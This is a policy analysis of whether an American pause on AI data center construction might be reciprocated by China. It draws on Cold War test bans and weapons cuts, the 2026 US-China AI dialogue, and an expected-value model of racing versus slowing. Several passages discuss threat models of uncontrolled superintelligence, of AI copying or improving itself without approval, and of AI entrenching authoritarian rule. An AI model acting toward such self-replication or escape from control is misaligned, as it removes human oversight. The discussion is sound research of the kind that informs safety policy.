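| First step | Who was ahead | What the first mover gave up | Could it be undone? | Could the other side see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in nuclear tests, 1958–61 | United States, with roughly eight times as many warheads | All tests | Yes, in weeks or months | Large explosions yes, preparations no |
| Kennedy's halt, 1963 | United States | Tests in the atmosphere | Yes, in months | Yes, mainly from fallout |
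| American limits on missiles and bombers, 1967–79 | United States at first, roughly level by 1979 | More missile launchers, then a new bomber | Yes, over several years | Yes, by satellite |
| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | Probably the United States | All biological weapons | Only by rebuilding the program | Partly |
| Bush's nuclear cuts, 1991 | United States overall, though the Soviets had more short-range warheads | Most short-range nuclear weapons | Yes, until the warheads were dismantled | Partly |
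| American pause in tests, 1992 | United States, far ahead of China | All tests | Yes, in a year or more | Mostly, with seismometers |

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin its own, so American officials dismissed the announcement as propaganda. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. After two final Soviet tests in early November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing for almost three years, without a treaty or inspections.

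On 30 August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion in history. Such a series takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers had evidently been getting ready while their diplomats negotiated. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not begin a major series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

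The episode shows that informal restraint can last three years, longer than most of the pauses that AI safety advocates discuss. It also shows how a country that is behind can prepare during a pause and end it when ready. The instruments that detected explosions did not detect the preparations. China could similarly stockpile chips during an American halt.

By June 1963, both countries had finished large nuclear test series and had come close to war over Cuba. President Kennedy announced in a speech that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and on 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept a ban on all but underground tests. Negotiators finished the treaty on 25 July, 45 days after the speech. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months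 as a trial of Osgood's method. But Khrushchev had agreed to talks before Kennedy spoke, so the speech may only have sped up a deal that both men wanted.

The treaty covered only the tests that each side could detect from a distance. The United States wanted seven inspections a year to check for underground tests, but the Soviet Union would allow only two or three, and underground testing continued for decades.

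Some of the public pressure for the treaty came from mothers who protested because fallout had put radioactive strontium into milk and children's teeth. Many of them had no particular view about nuclear strategy. This is encouraging for safety advocates who want to work with people worried about water and electricity bills. But the treaty moved the explosions underground, where they no longer contaminated milk, and the protests faded while the arms race continued. Data center campaigners could likewise stop campaigning once they win lower bills and quieter cooling systems.

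In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise. He gave up little, because the United States could deter attacks with nuclear weapons and did not want to popularize a cheap alternative. The Soviet Union soon dropped its demand that any treaty also cover chemical weapons, and in 1972 the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which did not provide for inspections. Within about two years, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a secret weapons program disguised as civilian research, and the wider Soviet effort eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax accidentally released from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat.

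Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon. They assumed that the Americans had hidden their biological weapons program, even though the United States had destroyed its stockpile and turned over some of its laboratories to cancer research. American restraint led the Soviet Union to sign the Biological Weapons Convention but not to restrain its own program, partly because neither side could see enough of what the other was doing.

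The exchange in 1991 went much better. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships, and asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads without a treaty, much faster than negotiators ever had. American officials later complained, however, that Russia had not kept all the promises.

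Bush and Gorbachev had an unusual reason to agree, because Soviet officers had attempted a coup in August and both governments worried about who would control the warheads if the Soviet Union broke up. The weapons had also lost much of their military purpose since communist rule collapsed in Eastern Europe. Pause advocates hope governments will share the same fear of losing control over AI, but compute, unlike those warheads, is becoming more valuable.

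Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, gave the standard argument against showing restraint first when he told Congress in 1979 that the Soviets built weapons whether America built or cut. The United States stopped adding missile launchers in 1967, and the Soviet Union went on to deploy more than the Americans had. Carter canceled the B-1 bomber in 1977 without asking for anything in return, and the Soviets kept working on a similar bomber.

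Brown's evidence was weaker than it sounded. The United States had held its launchers constant, but it had put several warheads on each of many missiles and more than doubled its strategic warheads during the 1970s, so a Soviet planner would hardly have seen restraint. In 1983, the CIA also concluded that growth in Soviet weapons purchases had almost stopped after 1976, which Brown couldn't have known. Carter didn't accompany his decision on the B-1 with the invitation that Osgood recommended, so it doesn't show how the Soviets would have responded to one. But an invitation doesn't guarantee a response. When Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in August 1985 and urged the United States to follow, the Reagan administration kept testing, and he ended the moratorium after about 18 months.

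China's own record on nuclear tests may be the most relevant precedent. It denounced the 1963 test ban treaty as a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear powers' monopoly, and exploded its first bomb the next year. After the United States stopped all tests in 1992, China took almost four years to finish the tests it wanted, carrying out seven more before announcing its own halt in July 1996. It signed a comprehensive test ban two months later, though neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

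### Applying the conditions to data centers

Other countries could easily see a halt to American construction, because permits and moratoriums are public and satellites can photograph unfinished buildings. Chinese officials would see that American compute was growing more slowly, but they wouldn't know whether frontier training had slowed too, because photographs can't show how companies use the chips they already have.

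Recovering from a halt in data center construction would take much longer than resuming underground nuclear tests did in 1961. Washington could lift a national moratorium in a day, but new data centers would take a year or more to build. American developers would continue to have less compute than they had planned unless they then built unusually fast.

Limits on how companies use their compute have the opposite problem. A company could reverse Kokotajlo's proposed cap on research and training almost immediately, but China couldn't see from outside whether the company was obeying it. A first step that is both easy to see and quick to reverse may therefore need verification equipment or inspectors in place before it begins.

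The size of the step is another difficulty. Beijing is unlikely to change its policy because a township refused a 300-megawatt project, while a national halt on all construction would be a large step for Osgood, who wanted the first mover to keep its basic security throughout. Whether the United States would keep its security during a halt depends on how much of its lead rests on new compute, and the answer from Gan's equations changes with the assumptions about copying.

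Something in between might work better. The president could announce a 90-day halt to companies starting work on sites larger than one gigawatt, say the reason was fear of losing control of AI, and invite China to take any comparable step. Work on sites already under construction would continue. If China did nothing, the halt would expire, having delayed new starts by at most three months. Nobody in Congress or the White House has proposed this, and the Sanders bill is much stricter.

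China could also respond without giving anything up. It could match an American building halt by stopping construction in Ulanqab, which already has many idle server racks. Chinese companies could keep filling those racks with chips, so the halt would look equal to the American one but hold back almost no computing for some time. A serious Chinese response would have to limit something scarce in China. For example, the government could declare how many advanced chips the country has, cap the number used in any one training run, or let foreign experts test models before release.

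### Restraint or weakness

Chinese officials would probably see a county ban, or even New York's order, as a domestic dispute over where to put industrial buildings, not as restraint or weakness in dealing with China, because the governments imposing these measures don't make foreign policy.

If the bans spread, that analyst might conclude that the United States can no longer build what it needs. Chinese leaders have said in recent years that the East is rising and the West is declining, and widespread local bans would fit that view. Similarly, Soviet officials often said that economic trouble or public opinion had forced capitalist governments in the West into restraint. A government that sees its rival's restraint as involuntary has little reason to return it, because it expects to get more by waiting.

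American voters' resistance could still make a treaty more believable. A Chinese negotiator has to worry that the next president will abandon whatever this one signs. If many Americans had already voted against AI data centers and wanted AI slowed for other reasons too, a president who broke the treaty would lose political support. The political scientist Robert Putnam described a related effect in 1988, when he argued that domestic constraints can strengthen a negotiator because the other side knows which terms voters will reject. The voters' resistance would reassure Beijing only if it believed that they object to superintelligence and would keep objecting if electricity became cheaper.

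### Bargaining chip or concession

State and local bans are poor bargaining chips with China because the federal government doesn't control them. The Trump administration can't offer to end New York's pause in exchange for a Chinese concession, since Hochul has already refused the president's demand to lift it. It also can't promise China that the pause will continue.

A moratorium that takes effect before talks begin and doesn't mention China is a concession. Beijing would already have what it wanted, so American bargaining power would come mostly from the threat to resume building. President Nixon made the usual argument for building first in 1969, when he asked Congress to fund a missile defense system, partly to have something to trade. He won the decisive Senate vote by the narrowest possible margin, and in 1972 he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty that strictly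 limited such systems on both sides. By contrast, when President Carter canceled the B-1 bomber, critics complained that he had got nothing in return.

Applied literally, Nixon's approach would have the United States build as many data centers as possible and then offer to stop. That may work for a weapon that is dangerous only when fired. But if more compute brings uncontrolled superintelligence closer, building the data centers adds to the danger that the treaty is supposed to prevent. Programs that begin as bargaining chips often outlast the negotiations, and companies and investors that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers would lobby to keep them.

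Eisenhower's offer in 1958 avoided part of this problem. It ran for one year, began on the day the talks opened and depended on the Soviet Union stopping as well. A moratorium on those terms would give the United States leverage as long as China believed that American construction would resume if it refused. The Sanders bill contains no such offer to China, even with its export clause.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

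American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI was on the agenda again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to an analysis published by Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, the meeting helped put AI into "a more pragmatic framework" and the long-term prospects for cooperation "remain promising".

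More specific talks followed in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng to discuss trade and their teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The American side proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security.

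Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results. The two countries agreed to set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", to hold the next exchange in November, and to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Nothing in the list limits chips, data centers, training or the release of models.

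The two governments even use different names for the dialogue. The White House said they had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and named the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Xinhua's list calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not just AI far beyond human ability.

Accounts of the summit were cautious. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that it had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said the leaders left without a formal AI agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was also unclear what would count as an incident or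 what each side would have to tell the other.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said of the talks that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

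On 10 November, Bessent was more hopeful about the next meeting. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

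Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day a new American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Back in the United States the next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be allowed to launch major military action by itself. He considered this a major achievement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

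The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), mentions no agreement about military decisions. It reports Xi's general call for human control and for more coordination on AI safety. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how such an agreement would work. Even if both governments keep the promise, companies can still train more capable models, because it restricts only how armies use AI.

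The two governments have therefore held the dialogue at least once, during the September trade talks. It isn't clear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor his remarks the next day describe a dialogue session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

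The 2026 talks don't test whether China would reciprocate, because the United States hasn't offered any restraint. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to stay ahead. The two countries have only promised each other to talk. The incident channel could still be useful later, because officials who know each other can react faster when something goes wrong. The Soviet and American governments agreed on their first hotline in June 1963, ten days after Kennedy's speech.

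### What Chinese officials and researchers say about limits

Chinese leaders have said for years that AI must stay under human control, and the phrase appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in 2023. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that countries couldn't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes worked, and he warned against uncontrolled competition. After the September summit, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

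Some Chinese researchers have been much more specific. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The signatories included Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. They also recommended that governments require developers to register models above certain compute or capability thresholds, which is close to what a treaty would need.

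The officials' statements stop well short of that. A government can favor human control and still build as much compute as it can, just as American officials do. China also has an obvious interest in slowing the country that is ahead, so it gives up little by calling for cooperation. But it has been more willing than the Trump administration to discuss international rules publicly. An American government that wanted to know whether Xi meant what he said could test him at little risk by proposing one of the scientists' red lines as a joint commitment and asking how each side would verify it.

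Chinese officials would have reasons to distrust the offer. The United States has tightened its chip controls while asking for talks, and a limit that froze each country's compute at its current level would preserve the American advantage. China objected to the 1963 test ban for much the same reason. It might therefore insist on a ceiling that both countries could eventually reach, or on access to chips, before it accepted inspections. An American building halt would partly address this complaint by letting China narrow the gap, though people who raise the race objection would see that as the policy's drawback.

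### The claim that China feeds the opposition

Some defenders of data centers say China is already encouraging Americans to stop building them. If so, Beijing presumably expects to gain from American bans and would be less likely to answer them with restraint of its own. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* describes the evidence, mainly from groups that support the industry. They say accounts linked to China, its proxies and countries in its sphere of influence are spreading posts against data centers, and that many of these are probably automated.

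None of the accounts in the sample Axios published is in China. One is based in South Asia, one in Africa and one in Poland. Two Facebook pages, "Indiana Life" and "Kansas Life", are run from Bangladesh and post repeatedly about the harm data centers will do to those states. The Indiana page has 44,000 followers. It is deceptive for foreigners to pose as neighbors in Indiana, but people abroad also run pages like these to earn advertising money from whatever makes Americans angry. Investigators would need evidence to blame China, such as payments, shared technical infrastructure or instructions from Chinese officials.

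Some of the posts are also based on real news. The African account's complaint about a Meta data center in Georgia drew on reporting like that in The New York Times, and the Polish account exaggerated a real prediction by the head of BlackRock. The groups admit they can't say precisely how many posts come from China and its proxies, but they have asked Congress to investigate. Representative Jason Smith, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, has accused American nonprofits of taking Chinese money to stir up opposition.

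Even proof that China was behind the posts wouldn't show that they changed many minds. In a Gallup survey in May 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building data centers in their communities. Elena Schlossberg, a campaigner in Northern Virginia, told Axios that she knows the opposition is organic because people all over the country ask her for help. She has an interest in saying so, but hundreds of local votes and crowded meetings are hard to fake from abroad.

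China may well be running some of these accounts, since its government has conducted covert campaigns on other divisive American issues. That would be weak evidence of how its leaders would respond to an official American offer. The Soviet Union spread propaganda against American nuclear weapons for decades and still signed treaties limiting its own.

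## Is losing the lead worse than continuing to race?

Two people could agree on every estimate of power capacity, smuggling and how long China would need to catch up, and still disagree about a moratorium. One mainly fears a world shaped by an authoritarian government with the strongest AI, and would accept some risk of disaster to prevent it. The other thinks a superintelligence that nobody controls would be equally fatal whether an American or a Chinese company built it, so which country wins matters only if people survive.

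Many people fear both that a Chinese win would make an AI takeover more likely and that it would lead to a worse future even if AI didn't take over. In the online discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, one participant attributed roughly two fifths of the harm to the first and three fifths to the second. Another had heard the same people give one reason in one conversation and the other in the next. The first reason is a forecast about which country would be more careful, while the second is mostly a judgment about what makes a future good.

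### Two arguments that racing is dangerous for the racer

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a rival could overtake the United States, that the race could start a war, and that humans could lose control of AI. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but think American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

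War could come from misjudgment, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count missiles by satellite. A government might also attack first if it thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. But Rendall and colleagues also argue that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that few would bomb a nuclear-armed country over apparently harmless research. They consider losing control of AI the gravest danger. A race leaves less time for alignment, encourages secrecy and rewards whoever takes the fewest precautions.

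Rendall and colleagues propose more safety research, including research that one country does alone and then gives away. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety research might likewise make everyone safer without reducing the American lead much. They don't propose that America stop building data centers.

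Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries make themselves less secure when they give up safety rules to move faster. The policy makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow developers significantly, and if arriving first brings more security than haste destroys. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, with uneven evidence:

- **A lasting lead.** The best American model's advantage in one popular ranking fell from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025. But measured in months, the lead has been short but persistent.
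- **Slow rules.** The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that included fixed deadlines. This shows that good rules cause less delay than bad ones, which is different from causing none.
- **More security.** Developers who rush could spread tools for propaganda, hacking and biological weapons. A rival doesn't have to build a dangerous model if it can steal or download one, and Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in 2023.

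The third argument is the strongest because it applies even if the United States wins. But Abiri is defending safety rules and says well-designed ones need not slow developers much, whereas a moratorium on data centers helps only by slowing them. Abiri's argument is therefore a good reply to politicians who cite China when they oppose safety testing, but a weaker reason to block construction.

### Whether anyone would spend the lead

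The best answer to both papers is Aschenbrenner and Amodei's argument that a country with a large enough lead can use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes both that China wouldn't attack before the United States finished and that Washington would want to use its advantage for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would want to, since it has sought dominance in AI without showing much concern for alignment.

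*Winning arms races* examines what the winner would do next. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann favored bombing Moscow, which might in theory have preserved American supremacy, but the government was never going to do it. An AI developer six months ahead would face a similar problem. It could use those months to work on safety, but it would still need some way to deal with the less careful developers behind it. If the lead is already gone, there are no spare months to use, and Lawfare argues that two countries that are nearly level should race less.

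### A comparison with illustrative numbers

A simple calculation separates the forecasts from the values. Give a good outcome under American leadership a value of 1, a good outcome under Chinese leadership a value of v, and catastrophe a value of 0. "Good" here means only that humans stay in control of AI. If c is the chance of catastrophe and p is the chance that the United States leads if there is no catastrophe, the expected value of a policy is

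(1 − c) × [p + (1 − p)v]

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and a 90% chance of American leadership, while slowing carries a 15% risk and a 75% chance. Nobody has measured the real values.

Racing: 0.80 × (0.90 + 0.10v) = 0.72 + 0.08v

Slowing: 0.85 × (0.75 + 0.25v) = 0.6375 + 0.2125v

Slowing is better if v is greater than

v* = [(1 − c_R)p_R − (1 − c_S)p_S] / [(1 − c_S)(1 − p_S) − (1 − c_R)(1 − p_R)]

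where R stands for racing and S for slowing. Here that is 0.0825 / 0.1325, or about 0.62. Slowing turns 5 percentage points of catastrophe into survival under Chinese leadership, but it also turns 8.25 points of American leadership into Chinese leadership. The first change has to be worth more than the second.

Readers can estimate their own v by imagining a choice between certain Chinese leadership and a gamble that ends in either American leadership or catastrophe. Someone with a v of 0.62 would accept up to a 38% chance of catastrophe to avoid Chinese leadership. Someone who would accept at most 10% has a v of 0.9 and should prefer slowing. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which taken literally implies a v below zero.

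The threshold changes a great deal with the forecasts:

| Change to the starting numbers | Slowing is better if v is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| Slowing cuts the risk to 10% | 0.31 |
| Slowing cuts the risk only to 18% | 0.84 |
| Slowing leaves an 80% chance of American leadership | 0.44 |
| Slowing leaves a 60% chance of American leadership | 0.81 |
| The risk is 50% with racing and 45% with slowing | 0.43 |
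| The United States races, then spends its lead to cut the risk to 15% | 1.00 |
| Slowing raises the risk to 22% | No value up to 1 |

People dispute all of these inputs. Supporters of a pause tend to think extra time would reduce the risk considerably, while Purser and other critics of a moratorium ask who would use the time. The effect on American leadership depends on how much of the lead comes from compute and how much of China's progress comes from copying. A construction ban could plausibly lead to the outcome in the last row, since Gan's equations gave a higher global risk for a freeze if the danger ends when the first country finishes.

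As the row about spending the lead shows, if racing first and pausing later would be just as safe as slowing now, slowing only reduces the chance of American leadership. If the United States had an even chance of spending its lead on a later pause, the average risk from racing would be 17.5% and the threshold would be 0.81.

Extreme forecasts can make v almost irrelevant. If the risk were 99% with racing and 95% with slowing, slowing would make survival five times as likely and would be better even if Chinese leadership were worth nothing. But someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone however long developers delay it would see no benefit from slowing in this comparison unless it led to a halt. If the risk with racing is 20%, someone whose v is 0 should support slowing only if it cuts the risk to below 4%, given the starting chances of leadership.

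AI's importance alone doesn't favor racing. Astral Codex Ten points out that the more important AI is, the more it matters that the free world gets it first. But if AI made every good outcome ten times as valuable, avoiding catastrophe would also matter ten times as much, and the threshold would stay at 0.62.

### Would authoritarian rule be permanent?

People with a low v often expect a Chinese victory to be permanent. Dictatorships have ended when leaders died, soldiers refused orders, economies failed or foreign armies won. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how AI could remove several of these weaknesses. AI could search vast amounts of data for dissenters. A regime could also save a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workers with fresh copies, so that their loyalty never changed. If one country became much more powerful than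 all the others combined, no foreign rival could remove its government.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower risk, in which people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labor and thinking. A government that no longer needed its citizens to work or fight would have less reason to listen to them.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. These states control people with threats and rewards, which don't work on autonomous AI agents. Automation would also leave many citizens unemployed and resentful. This is only partly reassuring. The argument about disobedient agents holds only if China's government can't control its most powerful AI, and in that case the likely result would be the catastrophe that both sides fear. A regime might be vulnerable while its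 AI was reliable enough for police work but not for everything, though nobody knows how long that stage would last.

*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* tentatively expects the average person's welfare to be fairly high even in a permanent Chinese-led future. A Communist Party that nobody could overthrow might tolerate more dissent, although entrenched regimes have rarely relaxed their control. The essay still favors American leadership, because it expects that a few leaders whom nobody could challenge would prevent the moral progress that the best futures require. On this view, v could be low even if most people were comfortable.

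Others fear suffering so great that it would be worse than extinction, which would make v negative. With v at −0.5 and the starting chances of leadership, slowing wouldn't be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk of catastrophe.

American leadership could also end in permanent rule by a few people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) found that features of AI systems that help authoritarian rule, such as centralized data and weak oversight, don't correspond neatly to a country's form of government. Rendall and colleagues worry that an American monopoly on superintelligence would empower a dictator in the United States. Suppose someone values American leadership at 1 and Chinese leadership at 0.4, then concludes that American leadership has a 20% chance of turning out as badly as Chinese leadership. American leadership would then be worth 0.88 on the original scale, and v, the value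 of Chinese leadership relative to American leadership, would rise to about 0.45.

People who think losing the lead would be worse usually point to America's elections, courts and free press. A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argued that these give the country several chances to change direction before anything becomes permanent. Another pointed out that the choice is rarely between an American AGI and a Chinese one, and more often whether China gets there 6 to 12 months or 3 to 6 months after the United States. Losing a few months of the lead would then give China control of the future only if those months were decisive.

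The risk of catastrophe may also depend on which country leads, though the formula assumes it doesn't. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, an essay from June 2026, suggests that a party obsessed with keeping power might be quicker to stop an AI that threatened it. But officials who noticed a problem might be afraid to report it, and the United States has more researchers working on the alignment of superintelligence. If a Chinese lead added 10 percentage points to the risk under either policy, the threshold would rise from 0.62 to 0.70. If it removed 10 points, the threshold would fall to 0.56.

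Fear of a rival's victory can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team values its own success at 1, disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

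Suppose there are two teams, capability ranges from 0 to 0.5, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If each thinks the other's victory is as bad as disaster, the chance of disaster is 75%. If each values the other's victory at 0.5, the chance falls to 50%, and at 0.75 or more, both teams choose complete safety. The risk therefore depends on the values of the governments and companies in the race. If the people running it are especially afraid of Chinese leadership, a citizen who isn't still faces a dangerous race.

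### If slowing could lead to an agreement

Suppose slowing also had a 20% chance of producing an agreement that cut the risk of catastrophe to 5% and kept the chance of American leadership at 90%. If no agreement followed, the starting numbers for slowing would apply. The threshold would fall from 0.62 to 0.36. With a 10% chance of agreement, it would be 0.50. If the chance of agreement were above about 38%, slowing would be better even for someone who gave Chinese leadership no value. These chances are illustrative, like the other numbers, and the 2026 talks provide little basis for choosing one.

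This calculation assumes that racing has no chance of producing an agreement. If racing and slowing were equally likely to produce the same agreement, the threshold would stay at 0.62. Critics of a moratorium think a larger lead would make an agreement more likely. If racing had a 20% chance of producing one and slowing had a 10% chance, the threshold would rise to about 0.75.

The terms of an agreement matter too. A 20% chance of an agreement giving the two countries equal control would leave the threshold at about 0.62 for someone who valued shared control halfway between American and Chinese leadership. If they valued it at 0.9 because neither government could dominate the other, the threshold would fall to 0.43.

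China's government could do the same calculation, placing a low value on American leadership, and also decide to race. As in Gan's game, both countries could end up worse off. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that this can happen even if one country ends up with more power over the other.
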